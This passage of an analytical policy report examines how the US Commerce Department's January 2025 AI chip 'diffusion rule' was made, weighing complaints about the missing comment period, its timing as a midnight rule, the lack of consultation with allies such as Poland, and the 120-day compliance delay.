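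- **Favored partners:** the list shrank from 20 to 18, as BIS dropped Poland and Switzerland. This made the rule stricter, which was the opposite of what the associations wanted.
- **Supply chains:** Raimondo pointed out that the rule let chips move freely for packaging and testing. Glueck's January 5 post already names the exception that did this, so BIS had not added it in answer to the final week's complaints. It could have come out of earlier private talks.

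An official told reporters that waiting longer would have led to "significant stockpiling", including by China, and recalled that Huawei had bought years' worth of chips for its telecom equipment before strict controls applied to it. A comment period would have given buyers time to stockpile, but so did the 120 days before compliance was required, and Reuters had already reported the plan in December. BIS reduced the incentive to stockpile by counting chips toward the country caps from January 1, and it could have included the same starting date in a proposal.

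Raimondo relied most on comments that were still to come. She hoped that the Trump administration would use the 120 days to listen to experts, companies and partner countries. She openly acknowledged that the rule might need correcting, and The Washington Times (2025) quotes her as telling reporters, "I fully expect the next administration may make changes as a result". The new administration, rather than the officials who had written the rule, would read the comments.

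### What companies could do with a leaked draft

The December statements show that the rule did not take the largest companies by surprise. Oracle knew the country list, the length of the text and most of its license exceptions. Some members of Congress also knew of the plan. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), whose members favored a global approach to the problem, wrote to Raimondo about the plan on January 2.

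But companies could not be sure that BIS would publish the rule they were criticizing. The December letter warned that exporters would have to gather their competitors' sales figures, but under the final rule BIS kept the count for each country. Glueck wrote that country caps would govern the exception for small orders and make it almost meaningless. In the final rule, that exception had its own limit for each buyer, separate from the country cap. Either BIS changed these provisions or the critics had misread them. Outsiders cannot tell which, because BIS never published the draft. If BIS had issued a formal proposal, it could have corrected a misreading in public or explained its changes.

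BIS also had no duty to answer objections to a leaked text. Glueck, for example, had asked about replacement chips, and in April SIA was still complaining that the caps made no allowance for replacing a failed chip where no other exception applied. This was a practical question about how data centers work, and BIS could have settled it without giving up any part of its policy.

A leak also favors companies with good connections. Oracle could get the draft and publish an analysis of it, but a small cloud company, or a hospital abroad that wanted to buy chips, probably could not. Their interests may also differ from Oracle's. SIA argued in its April comments that the system for approving large data center companies would favor a few of them at the expense of smaller American providers. Officials who met only the largest firms might never have heard that objection.

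Glueck's claim that there was "no consultation" is probably too strong, since officials say they took private input and companies did lobby them. The evidence better fits CCIA's account that there was some contact with companies, but BIS gave them no official text to analyze before the rule became law.

### The commercial motive

The companies had a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia sold more chips abroad than in the United States and had over 80 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The associations opposed the caps themselves, and most of their December letter is about lost markets and Chinese competition, with one paragraph on procedure.

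SIA asked for a proposed rule or no rule. Either would have kept the caps from taking effect under Biden, so the procedural request would also have served these companies' commercial aim.

There is good reason to be skeptical when a company says that nobody listened to it, because a company that loses an argument can easily describe the result as a lack of consultation. Officials had a similar incentive to make a few meetings sound like a thorough process. The case for prior comment does not depend on trusting either side, because everyone agrees that BIS published no proposal. A company's financial interest does not make its information useless, but BIS would have had to check that information against other evidence, as agencies do with any interested party.

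Industry was not unanimous about the rule. Anthropic, which develops AI models, supported the framework as a chance for the United States to extend its lead. An open comment period would have put this disagreement on the public record before officials settled the rule, and let them compare the chip sellers' predictions with the views of a company that wanted the controls.

Some evidence also suggests that the procedural complaint was more than a pretext. In June 2025, a month after the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, Woolf was still urging BIS to work with industry on its next chip controls so that it would get them "right the first time", though he credited the new officials with being open to specific questions. Felice Laird, a consultant who mostly advises smaller companies, told the same meeting that BIS's interest in industry input seemed to be "falling apart".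 That September, BIS began limiting most public sessions of its advisory committees to 15 minutes, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). Chip companies still wanted to protect their sales from whatever BIS wrote next, but they were now making the complaint to an administration whose approach to AI they had welcomed.

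## The objection to issuing the rule in an administration's last week

A midnight rule is a regulation that an outgoing administration issues between a presidential election and its successor's inauguration. Scholars usually reserve the term for transitions in which the White House changes party, according to *In the Midnight Hour* (Balla, Carrigan and colleagues, 2025), a study of public participation in such rules. The diffusion rule fits both definitions. BIS released it 69 days after Donald Trump won the 2024 election and a week before he took office.

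Administrations of both parties issue "midnight rules" near the end of their terms. The number of pages in the Federal Register rises by an average of 17 percent in the three months after a presidential election, according to a 2008 study cited in ACUS's *Midnight Rules* (2012). According to Goldbeck's *Trump's Raucous 'Midnight'*, these rules are usually priorities that the outgoing administration wants in place before the next one can block them.

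Critics argue that the officials who issue midnight rules will not have to answer for the results, that haste makes the rules worse, and that the next administration inherits a policy it did not choose. The last complaint is the strongest against the diffusion rule, because the rule needed years of work from the new administration.

### Accountability to voters

An administration that has lost an election has little more to fear from voters. Some critics believe that presidents deliberately hold back controversial rules until then, which weakens the political check on regulators. ACUS found isolated cases where this may have happened. But it concluded that most midnight rules were under way long before the election and came late because of outside delays, deadlines or a natural wish to finish work before leaving.

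The diffusion rule seems to fit ACUS's general finding. According to Sullivan, agencies worked on it for eight months, so they started around May 2024, when Biden was still running for re-election. However, BIS published no draft before the November vote, so voters could not have taken the rule into account. ACUS advises agencies to put significant proposals out for comment well before an election and to finish them before it where possible, but BIS did neither.

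The argument from accountability could also apply to a president's entire second term, since the president never faces the voters again. Few people would treat four years of regulations as suspect for that reason. Officials about to leave may also find it easier to resist lobbying, which could be an advantage when regulating companies with as much money at stake as the chip makers.

Public comment, like elections, is a check on regulators, and most midnight rules go through it. Balla and colleagues read the Federal Register documents for 962 rules important enough for White House review, from the years around the four changes of party in the presidency between 2000 and 2021. Comment periods averaged 85 days for midnight rules and 79 days for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agencies extended the comment period for 25 percent of midnight rules and 16 percent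 of the others. Comment periods were longest, averaging 139 days, for midnight rules that an administration had proposed before its last two years.

Balla and colleagues conclude that midnight rules do not lack democratic legitimacy, at least in how agencies invite comment, but they did not study whether agencies considered the comments. Their results do not help BIS, because it took no comments before the diffusion rule became law. If anything, they make the rule look unusual among midnight rules, although taking no prior comments was normal for export controls.

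### Whether haste made the rule worse

Agencies in a hurry may skimp on analysis, and the White House may have less time to catch their mistakes. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. *The Consequences of Midnight Regulations and Other Surges in Regulatory Activity*, a paper in *Public Choice*, finds that agencies send OIRA nearly twice as many economically significant rules as usual near the end of an administration, and that each additional such rule shortens the average review of all rules by about two-thirds of a day.

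In *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (2016), Public Citizen, a consumer group that generally favors regulation, reports that OIRA's final reviews of economically significant rules averaged 47 days during the 2000 and 2008 transitions, compared with 48 days at other times. But reviews during the 2000 transition averaged 50 days, 11 days longer than earlier that year, while those during the 2008 transition averaged 44 days, 12 days shorter.

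Review time is only a rough guide to quality. Balla and colleagues cite five studies that found weaker cost-benefit analyses behind midnight rules. Jack Beermann, a law professor, wrote the 2012 report behind the ACUS recommendations. According to Ballotpedia's *Midnight rulemaking*, he saw no strong indication that midnight rules are of lower quality, but thought the practice breeds cynicism and distrust of government. Three of the five studies came out after his report, so the case that quality suffers is somewhat stronger now than it was then.

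It is harder to say whether haste damaged this rule. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Midnight Regulation Phenomenon* notes that a regulation can easily take four years or more from start to publication. Eight months is quick by comparison, especially for a rule that covered nearly every country. The unanswered question about replacement chips is the kind of gap one would expect from rushed work.

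But BIS might have left the same gap even if it had issued the rule in September, because it would still have skipped prior comment. The trade associations also said that officials had classed the rule as not economically significant. If so, BIS could have done a lighter cost-benefit analysis at any time of year. Many of the faults that critics blamed on the timing could therefore have come from the procedure.

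### A policy for the next administration to run

ACUS recommends that outgoing officials consider giving a midnight rule an effective date at least 90 days into the new administration. This gives the new administration time to review the rule and, if it wants, withdraw it after notice and comment before it binds anyone. BIS partly achieved this by setting a compliance date of May 15, 115 days after the inauguration, but the rule took effect a week before the inauguration.

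ACUS also asks outgoing administrations to explain a midnight rule's timing in its preamble. Near the start of the diffusion rule, BIS explained why it was delaying compliance, but not why it was issuing the rule that week.

The 115 days gave the Trump administration time to decide what to do about the rule, but its appointees would also have overseen nearly all the work of running it. BIS would have had to vet data center companies, weigh security assurances from foreign governments, and count chips against each country's cap until the end of 2027. The appointees also had to act by May 15, a date their predecessors had picked, or a policy they disliked would start to bind exporters.

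ACUS advises outgoing officials to leave rules about the government's own operations to the people who will work under them, unless there is a pressing need to act. The diffusion rule mainly regulated companies, so this advice did not strictly apply. The reasoning still fits, because the rule's licensing system would have depended heavily on BIS's staff and on the cooperation of other governments.

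Defenders of late rules can reply that a president keeps the same legal powers until noon on January 20. A ban on rulemaking between the election and the inauguration would block rules for about 5 percent of every term. Beermann called such bans "a cure that is likely to be worse than the disease", as quoted in Roll Call's *Obama Inches Closer to Midnight Rules* (2012). ACUS also opposed a general shutdown, partly because many agencies have statutory deadlines. But it thought it might be desirable to defer significant and especially controversial rules until after the transition. The diffusion rule was both, and BIS had no statutory deadline for issuing it.

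The Biden administration's best reason for not waiting was the danger it saw in AI. The White House argued that "countries of concern" were already using AI, including American-made AI, for purposes such as mass surveillance and offensive cyber operations. On this view, leaving the rule to Trump would have delayed it by months while new officials took up their posts and learned the subject.

That is a reasonable argument for having a rule ready, but a weaker one for issuing it in January. BIS did not plan to enforce the new restrictions until May, by which time the Trump administration would be in charge. The new officials would gain several months by inheriting a finished rule if they liked the policy, but they could also drop it before it restricted any shipments. Issuing the rule early could therefore reduce the danger only if the new administration kept it.

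It therefore matters how much the two administrations talked. ACUS advises outgoing administrations to share information about pending rules with their successors. Biden officials claimed they had briefed the incoming Trump team, which would have followed that advice. Their claim does not establish that the Trump team saw the text, had time to suggest changes or agreed with any of it. A briefing on a nearly finished rule would have prevented a surprise, but it would not have given the new officials a say in the decision. In May 2025, Commerce called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", a description GAO later quoted.

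### What lawmakers objected to

Some members of Congress wanted the Biden administration to act before it left office. On January 2, 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Raimondo about the coming rule. They said that the United States needed "a global answer" to China's efforts to get around chip controls worldwide, and strongly encouraged her to go ahead. They did not suggest leaving the decision to Trump, although Biden's term had only 18 days left.

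Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wanted stricter terms. They asked BIS to deny advanced chips to any country that hosts a Chinese military base, or that regularly hosts Chinese military assets or intelligence capabilities under a comparable agreement. They proposed withholding the weights of the most advanced closed models from any country with Huawei cloud infrastructure. They also wanted BIS to update the rules more than once a year as smugglers changed their tactics. They wrote only that "reasonable minds can differ" about the draft's complexity.

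Republican senators were much more hostile by April. Seven of them, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative. Sen. Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) includes the full letter. The senators called it a "rushed midnight rule" but made almost no other procedural complaint, and they did not mention the missing comment period or any failure to consult industry.

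The rest of the letter was about the policy itself. The senators objected to the tiers, to Israel's place in Tier 2, and to requirements they thought companies would struggle to meet and the government would struggle to enforce. They expected Tier 2 buyers to turn to cheap Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology outside American controls. They overstated one point when they wrote that only Tier 1 countries would have access to American technology, since they then described limits on what Tier 2 countries could buy.

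Two House Republicans, Rep. McCormick (2025) and Scott Franklin, wrote a similar letter on April 30. They called the rule "hastily prepared", but otherwise argued that it would cut American firms off from growing markets. They feared that China would fill the gap, as they believed it had with 5G networks, and urged Lutnick to make sure that the rule did not come into effect in its current form. The rule had already been in effect since January 13, but they could still prevent its enforcement.

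Most of these critics wanted a different rule. McCormick and Franklin offered to help Commerce write a narrower one. When news of the planned rescission came out in May, Sen. Pete Ricketts welcomed it and said he looked forward to working on a replacement (*Ricketts Statement on Trump Administration’s Plan to Rescind Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). In July, Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren also called for a replacement in a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She agreed with critics that the rule was "overly complicated and burdensome", but said its replacement should keep the center of AI infrastructure in the United States and set strong security requirements for facilities abroad.

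If BIS had issued the rule in the middle of Biden's term, the April letters could have stayed nearly the same. The senators used the timing to make the rule look careless, but their case against it depended on its caps and tiers.

### The regulatory freeze of January 20

New presidents commonly order agencies to pause and review the rules their predecessors were finishing. Biden did so in 2021, as the Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* describes. Trump signed a similar order on his first day back in office, printed in the Federal Register as *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025). It prohibited agencies from issuing new rules until a Trump appointee had approved them, and required them to withdraw any rule they had sent to the Federal Register but not yet published. The diffusion rule had been published on January 15, so agencies could not withdraw it this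 way.

A separate paragraph directed agencies to consider postponing the effective dates of rules they had already published for 60 days. The wording is ambiguous. It covers "any rules that have been published in the Federal Register", and then rules "issued in any manner" that "have not taken effect". Read literally, the first phrase includes published rules already in force, such as the diffusion rule.

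The White House budget office read the postponement paragraph more narrowly. *Implementation of Regulatory Freeze* (Vaeth, 2025), guidance that its acting director issued the same day, told agencies to identify published rules that had "not yet taken effect". This reading is also more sensible, because an agency cannot postpone a date that has already passed. The diffusion rule therefore fell outside the paragraph, because BIS had made it effective on January 13. The paragraph would have covered the rule if BIS had made it effective on May 15 instead.

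BIS had an ordinary reason to choose an early date, even if the choice may look like a deliberate way around the freeze, since exporters could start using the new license exceptions at once. Postponing the rule for sixty days from January 20 would have done little for its critics, because the delay would have ended on March 21, almost two months before anyone had to obey the new restrictions. It would only have kept exporters from using the exceptions until then.

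The new administration had other options. Trump reserved the power to extend the freeze to earlier actions that frustrated its purpose. BIS's new leaders could also have moved the compliance date by issuing a short rule without notice and comment, because ECRA exempted them from that process, as it had their predecessors.

According to Ballotpedia's summary, Beermann believed that incoming administrations have adequate tools for dealing with the few midnight rules that cause real problems. Noll and Revesz (2019) found that the first Trump administration used such tools far more aggressively than earlier administrations had, against significant rules from as far back as 2015. By 2025, outgoing officials had good reason to expect a hostile successor to try to undo their work, whether they had finished it in the last week or a year earlier.

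### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 (CRA) lets Congress cancel a new rule by a fast-track resolution. Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send a copy of the rule and a report on it to the House, the Senate and the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Congress then has a period, usually described as 60 days, in which to use the fast-track procedures. The most important of these prevents a minority of senators from blocking a vote by filibuster. Long recesses do not count toward the 60 days, so the period can last for months.

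The President must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto. Presidents seldom agree to cancel their own administration's rules, so the CRA is most useful just after the White House changes party. In 2025, Trump signed a resolution by Texas Republican Ted Cruz cancelling a December 2024 rule on gas water heaters, as announced in Cruz's *Sen. Cruz Resolution Overturning Biden Appliance Regulation Signed into Law*.

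A "look-back" provision stops agencies from escaping review by finishing rules just before Congress adjourns. If an agency submits a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of a session, the next session gets a new review period, so a new Congress can cancel rules from the previous summer or fall. Congress did not need the provision for the diffusion rule, which was released ten days after the new, Republican-controlled Congress met on January 3. Submitting the rule then would have started the ordinary review period under that Congress.

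The evidence that BIS sent the diffusion rule to Congress is indirect. In its 2026 decision, GAO treated the rule as having taken effect on January 13, 2025, and under the CRA a rule cannot take effect until the agency has submitted it, which suggests that BIS did. But GAO was deciding whether the CRA applied to the later announcement that the rule would not be enforced, so its description of the earlier rule is weak evidence that BIS submitted it.

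Under the CRA, "major" rules also include those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. A major rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the Federal Register publishes it, whichever is later. Exceptions include one for national security, which requires an executive order. A 60-day delay from publication would have kept the diffusion rule from taking effect until mid-March. The rule would not have been in force on January 20, so the postponement paragraph in Trump's freeze would have covered it.

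Officials probably did not treat the rule as major. BIS made it effective two days before publication, and the associations complained that officials had classed it as not economically significant. The "major" and "economically significant" categories largely overlap. The rule's Federal Register entry marks it as "significant" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but that broader label also covers rules that raise novel legal or policy issues. Even so, the cost of the chips probably put the rule over the $100 million threshold.

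Congress never cancelled the diffusion rule. The Republicans who wrote to Lutnick in April asked Commerce to withdraw it and did not mention a resolution of disapproval. They may have had a practical reason to prefer withdrawal. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, a successful resolution also bars the agency from issuing another rule in "substantially the same form". Courts have rarely had to decide how similar a new rule can be. A resolution could have given companies grounds to challenge any later system of worldwide chip licensing, including the replacement Ricketts wanted. Commerce could withdraw the rule without that risk.

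## The objection that allies were not consulted

A government planning an export control can involve its allies to different degrees. It can notify them shortly before it announces its decision, consult them while it can still change the plan, or agree with them that each government will restrict the same goods under its own law. The United States reached this last kind of agreement with Japan and the Netherlands, which restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023.

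Poland complained that it had heard nothing beforehand and that BIS had placed it in Tier 2, below countries such as Germany. In their public statements, the European Commission and the three Baltic states complained only about the ranking. European governments were not asking for joint controls in January 2025. Consulting Poland could have prevented the surprise without changing its tier.

### What ECRA requires

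Congress has long wanted the United States to coordinate export controls with its allies, because a control works better if buyers cannot get the same goods from another country, and because American exporters lose less business if their foreign competitors face similar limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* traces this coordination back to 1949 and describes CoCom, an informal Cold War committee that worked largely out of public view.

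In the Export Control Reform Act's statement of policy, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress wrote that multilateral controls "are most effective" and that export controls "should be coordinated with the multilateral export control regimes", the standing groups in which governments agree on which goods to restrict. Controls that the United States imposes alone generally work less well on goods that are widely available abroad, and Congress wanted such controls limited to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests.

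The sentence about coordination uses "should", but the next section of the statute uses "shall". The President must "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments" in imposing controls that are consistent, as far as possible, with American ones. The President therefore has a duty to try, but Congress did not say which governments to approach or require the approach to come before the control. In practice it has sometimes come afterwards. The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, months before Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own limits.

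The duty also does not fit the diffusion rule well, because Congress wanted other governments to restrict their own exports, whereas Poland and Portugal were customers for advanced AI chips and did not compete with American suppliers. The duty still had some relevance to them, because BIS needed their help to stop buyers from passing chips on to China. But it did not require BIS to ask a foreign government how many chips its companies should be allowed to buy.

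A critic could also cite ECRA's policy statement, which lets officials use the act's powers "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" that Congress listed, including coordination. Read strictly, this would rule out almost any control that the United States imposed alone. Congress cannot have meant that, since the same list accepts such controls for specific purposes. A challenger would also have had to meet the demanding *ultra vires* standard, and would almost certainly have failed.

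BIS could fairly have argued that the tiers were a way to seek cooperation, because they rewarded governments that guarded against diversion, the passing of chips to forbidden buyers. But such a reward works only if governments know how to earn it.

### How many allies were outside Tier 1

The Tier 1 list, as AGORA reproduces it, includes 10 of the European Union's 27 members and leaves out 17. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names the same 17. The list includes 13 of NATO's 32 members, counting the United States, and leaves out 19. One industry association put the number of NATO allies left out at "more than twenty", which was slightly too high.

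| Member of | Number outside Tier 1 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| EU and NATO | 14 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |
| EU only | 3 | Austria, Cyprus, Malta |
| NATO only | 5 | Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Turkey |

Cyprus was in Tier 3.

The division was roughly between old and new members. BIS left all 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004, most of them formerly communist, out of Tier 1. But it also left out Portugal, Luxembourg and Iceland, which helped found NATO in 1949, and included Ireland, which has never joined NATO.

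BIS set two tests for Tier 1. The government had to have measures to prevent advanced technology from being diverted, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies. BIS named the countries that passed but did not explain why any other country had failed. The first test is fairly concrete, and a government could have answered it with evidence about its customs service and licensing laws. The second is so vague that it is hard to know what evidence would count.

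### What European governments complained about

The European Commission, the EU's executive, responded on the day of release with the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. The two commissioners objected to limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that selling the EU chips without limits was in America's own economic and security interest, since the EU was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. They wrote that they had "already shared" their concerns with the outgoing administration and looked forward to dealing with the next one, and they did not complain of being surprised.

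Some contact had therefore taken place by January 13. The statement does not show whether the US government had asked for the Commission's views or the Commission had volunteered them after reading about the plan in the press, as it could have done since December.

The Baltic foreign ministers also objected to the ranking. In the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, they cited the paragraph of the regulation that lists the Tier 1 countries and regretted that it left out several other countries. They offered to work with the Commission and Washington on the problem.

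*Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a report by the Polish state news agency PAP, quotes Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs, as saying he was "very surprised" to find Poland on the list. He said the United States had not informed Poland of its decision, and his ministry's press office added that the ministry had never been consulted on the matter. Gawkowski also called the decision "incomprehensible" and wanted Washington to treat all EU countries alike.

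The press office spoke only for the digital ministry, and Washington might have warned the foreign ministry instead. But Gawkowski's own claim covered the whole country, and in PAP's report the foreign ministry did not contradict him. Poland also had a particular reason to be surprised, since the leaked draft had included it among the favored partners.

The cap itself was not an immediate problem for Poland. Dariusz Standerski, Gawkowski's deputy, told Polish radio that the country was using less than 10 percent of its new limit, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025). That would be fewer than 5,000 H100s. But PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute, predicted that 50,000 advanced chips would eventually be too few for private companies in a Tier 2 country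 to create leading AI models.

Much of the anger was about status. President Andrzej Duda said Poland had ended up in "the second basket" (as translated in Small Wars Journal), among countries that Washington did not consider its most trusted friends. Advance notice would have done little to resolve this complaint, though it might have let Duda raise it earlier.

Talks began on January 15, when a Polish deputy foreign minister discussed the restrictions with the American ambassador. The Polish foreign ministry said the United States had promised consultations at both political and technical levels. The Biden administration had five days left, so the promise was left to its successor to keep. Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February, according to a news report carried by FroggyWeb. In the same report, Standerski called the talks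 with the new administration "very constructive" and saw a good chance that Poland would move to Tier 1. He also said the Biden administration had been unable to give a specific reason for placing Poland in Tier 2. He told a parliamentary committee that the new administration would review feedback from Poland, other countries and companies until May 15, Polskie Radio reported.

Standerski had an obvious interest in blaming those who had left office and flattering those who could help. But his remark about the missing reason is consistent with the published rule, which gives none.

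Fox Business named Portugal and Switzerland among the countries facing new restrictions, but Poland's double complaint should not be attributed to either. The Commission's objection, made on behalf of member states including Portugal, was about unequal treatment. Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, so the Commission's statement did not cover it. Like Poland, it had been on the leaked list of favored partners. If that list was accurate, American officials changed their minds about Poland and Switzerland in the last few weeks before the rule was issued, and those two countries had the strongest claim to a warning.

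### The single market

The most practical European objection concerned the EU's single market, which lets goods, services and companies move among the 27 members with few barriers. In an oral question to the Commission, members of the European Parliament complained that the rule split the market into tiers and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. They planned to debate it on February 11. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for the European technology industry, also objected that the United States was treating EU members and NATO allies unequally.

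Under the rule, a German company could have signed the Tier 1 certificate and bought any number of chips for a data center in Germany. It would then have needed BIS's permission to send some of them to its own subsidiary in Warsaw, although goods normally travel between Germany and Poland without customs checks. It would also have promised not to rent a Polish customer enough computing power to train a model above the rule's threshold. A Polish company could not have used the exception, even for a data center in Berlin.

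EU law generally forbids member states from favoring their own companies over those of other members. EU law did not bind BIS, but companies that followed the certificate would have had to sort their European customers by nationality.

The single market also made the tiers hard for BIS to enforce, if chips can cross from a Tier 1 country into a Tier 2 country without a customs check. BIS would have relied on companies to sign the certificates honestly, and on help from national authorities that had little reason to police a border inside their own market.

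BIS could reply that the EU is not a single country for export controls. Member states share rules on exports of sensitive goods, but each issues its own licenses and does its own enforcement, and BIS might reasonably have trusted some more than others. That could justify treating member states differently when chips arrive from outside the EU. It is a weaker reason for restricting a German company's transfer of chips to its own Polish subsidiary, because the company would remain responsible for them.

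Consultation is good at finding this kind of problem, because European trade officials deal with the single market every day, unlike most American export lawyers. BIS could have kept the tiers but let approved companies move chips within the EU, for example, or negotiated one set of security assurances with the EU as a whole. But the Commission had passed on its concerns by the day of release. If those concerns included the single market, American officials went ahead despite having heard the objection, and more consultation might not have helped.

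### The administration's side

The White House said it had engaged foreign allies and partners but did not identify them. In the opening of the rule, BIS described a year of work with experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, but did not mention discussions with any foreign government.

The White House's claim and Gawkowski's can both be true. Officials may have talked mainly to the governments they expected to put in Tier 1, whose help they most needed, and said little to the rest. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the loudest complaint of surprise came from a country that BIS had moved down. It would also mean that officials consulted the allies with the least reason to object.

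There are good reasons not to negotiate a ranking of countries in the open. Every government below the top would lobby to move up, and could fairly ask why its neighbor had done better. The answer might depend on secret intelligence about smuggling, or on doubts about a government's reliability that diplomats would not want to put in writing. Washington could also offer a higher rank in exchange for concessions. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists leverage for country-to-country deals as one of the rule's three priorities, alongside control over the technology and the promotion of American products. Washington would have lost some of that leverage by settling every country's rank in advance.

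However, diplomats routinely consult in confidence. Officials could have discussed the two tests for Tier 1 without showing anyone the list. Oracle had also published the draft's favored countries on December 19, so consulting Poland in early January would have revealed very little.

The administration could also point out that a country's cap was not fixed, since BIS could as much as double it in return for security assurances. The State and Commerce Departments could open talks on these assurances, or a company applying for a license could ask for a higher cap and give BIS the names of foreign officials to contact. The rule included a list of countries that had given assurances, but it was empty when BIS published the rule. The rule thus provided for talks with allies, but BIS scheduled them for after it became law.

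Under the rule as written, assurances could not move a country into Tier 1. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, compared the tiers to classes on a train, where a country could upgrade to business class but not to first class. BIS could still have added a country to the Tier 1 list by amending the regulation, as Standerski hoped. But the rule gave governments no procedure for requesting such a change, and a government that did not know which test it had failed would have struggled to make its case.

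When Commerce dropped the rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a research firm. That is an objection to the ranking, and consulting those countries first would not have answered it unless BIS had also been willing to change the list.

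## The 120-day delay and the comments it brought in

Companies and foreign governments could respond to the official text because BIS published the rule four months before requiring compliance with its new restrictions. Critics used the time to find real faults in the rule, but the schedule left BIS almost no time to fix them before compliance began.

### The dates

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025. Exporters had to comply from May 15, which was 120 days after the Federal Register published the rule on January 15. Comments were also due on May 15.

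Data center companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet three sets of security requirements, covering chip and data protection, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Some of these could have meant rebuilding. For example, BIS prohibited windows in server areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Each company would also have needed an outside assessor to certify every year that it met the basic security standards.

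BIS included a saving clause for goods in transit. Exporters could finish a shipment under the old rules by June 16, but only if the chips were already aboard a carrier on May 15, on their way to a port to fill an actual order.

BIS said it set the delay to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it before they had to comply. The agency "strongly encouraged" comments and cited ECRA's call for rules with "the flexibility to be adapted", which suggests that it expected to change the rule.

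The six trade associations complained about rules that take effect immediately. Their complaint would have been fairer against BIS's separate rule on chip foundries, published on January 16 (Federal Register, 2025), which gave exporters only 15 days to comply.

### Comments due on the day of compliance

The comment period ended on the day companies had to start complying with the rule. BIS could not have read or acted on objections filed that day before the requirements took effect.

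The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) filed its comments on April 15, a month early, to give the Trump administration time to use them. A month was still very short, because BIS would have had to settle any changes with the other departments involved in export controls and then publish them. After the chip controls of October 2022, BIS had taken about a year to respond to comments with a revised rule. Other organizations filed later, some in the last week.

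BIS could have closed the comment period in mid-March and kept the last two months for revisions. It could also have postponed compliance after seeing the comments, since it did not need to seek comment on a postponement either. The schedule therefore did not force BIS to enforce a faulty rule. But until BIS announced a change, companies had to prepare to comply with the existing rule even as they asked for revisions.

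The delay weakens the practical case for skipping notice but not the legal one, since ECRA's exemption does not depend on urgency. Agencies usually skip prior comment because a rule must bind people quickly, but BIS was willing to wait until May. BIS could have published the same text as a proposal on January 15, taken comments for 60 days, and still had 60 days to finish a final rule by May 15. That schedule would have been hard to meet for a rule that fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, but BIS would have had the comments before it made its decision.

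An interim final rule also had an advantage over a proposal for outgoing officials who believed in the policy, because it would start to bind exporters in May even if Trump's appointees did nothing. The officials did not give this as their reason for choosing it.

### The stockpiling argument

Officials had warned that buyers would stockpile chips if BIS waited longer, but the 120-day delay gave buyers time to stockpile too.

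The interim final rule gave buyers a fixed deadline, though, while a proposal might have left them free to buy for a year or longer. Buyers who see only a proposal have less reason to rush, because they can't be sure the limits will ever apply. But the length of the window probably matters more, since a company that needs the chips anyway loses little by ordering them early. The stockpiling argument therefore has some force against a slow proposal, but not much against one that BIS finished by May.

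Since October 2023, BIS had required a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, so Chinese companies could not lawfully stockpile them during the four-month delay. But BIS pointed to reports that some had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A company willing to evade the existing license requirement could keep doing so until May, when the worldwide requirement was supposed to let BIS see where chips were going.

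For lawful buyers in Tier 2 countries, BIS had a better answer than secrecy. If chips that arrived early in 2025 counted toward a country's cap, buying them before May would gain the country nothing. Unfortunately, BIS described the counting in several ways:

- In its questions and answers, it counted chips from January 1.
- In the preamble, the explanatory part of the rule, it counted "exports and reexports" from January 13.
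- In the regulation itself, it counted chips "licensed to each destination" from the beginning of 2025.

The difference between January 1 and January 13 is minor, but the word "licensed" could have mattered a great deal. Until May 15, an exporter needed no license to send chips to Poland or Portugal. On a literal reading of the regulation, chips shipped there in the spring would not have counted toward either country's allowance, so a Polish buyer could have stocked up without using any of Poland's 50,000 H100s. Under the preamble's wording, the same purchases would have used up part of that allowance.

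BIS presumably meant the stricter version. But people are bound by the regulation itself, and a company that relied on its wording would have had a reasonable argument. BIS could have removed the doubt by changing a few words, and a careful outside reader often notices this sort of problem. It is unclear whether buyers stockpiled in those months.

### How the delay made the rule easier to drop

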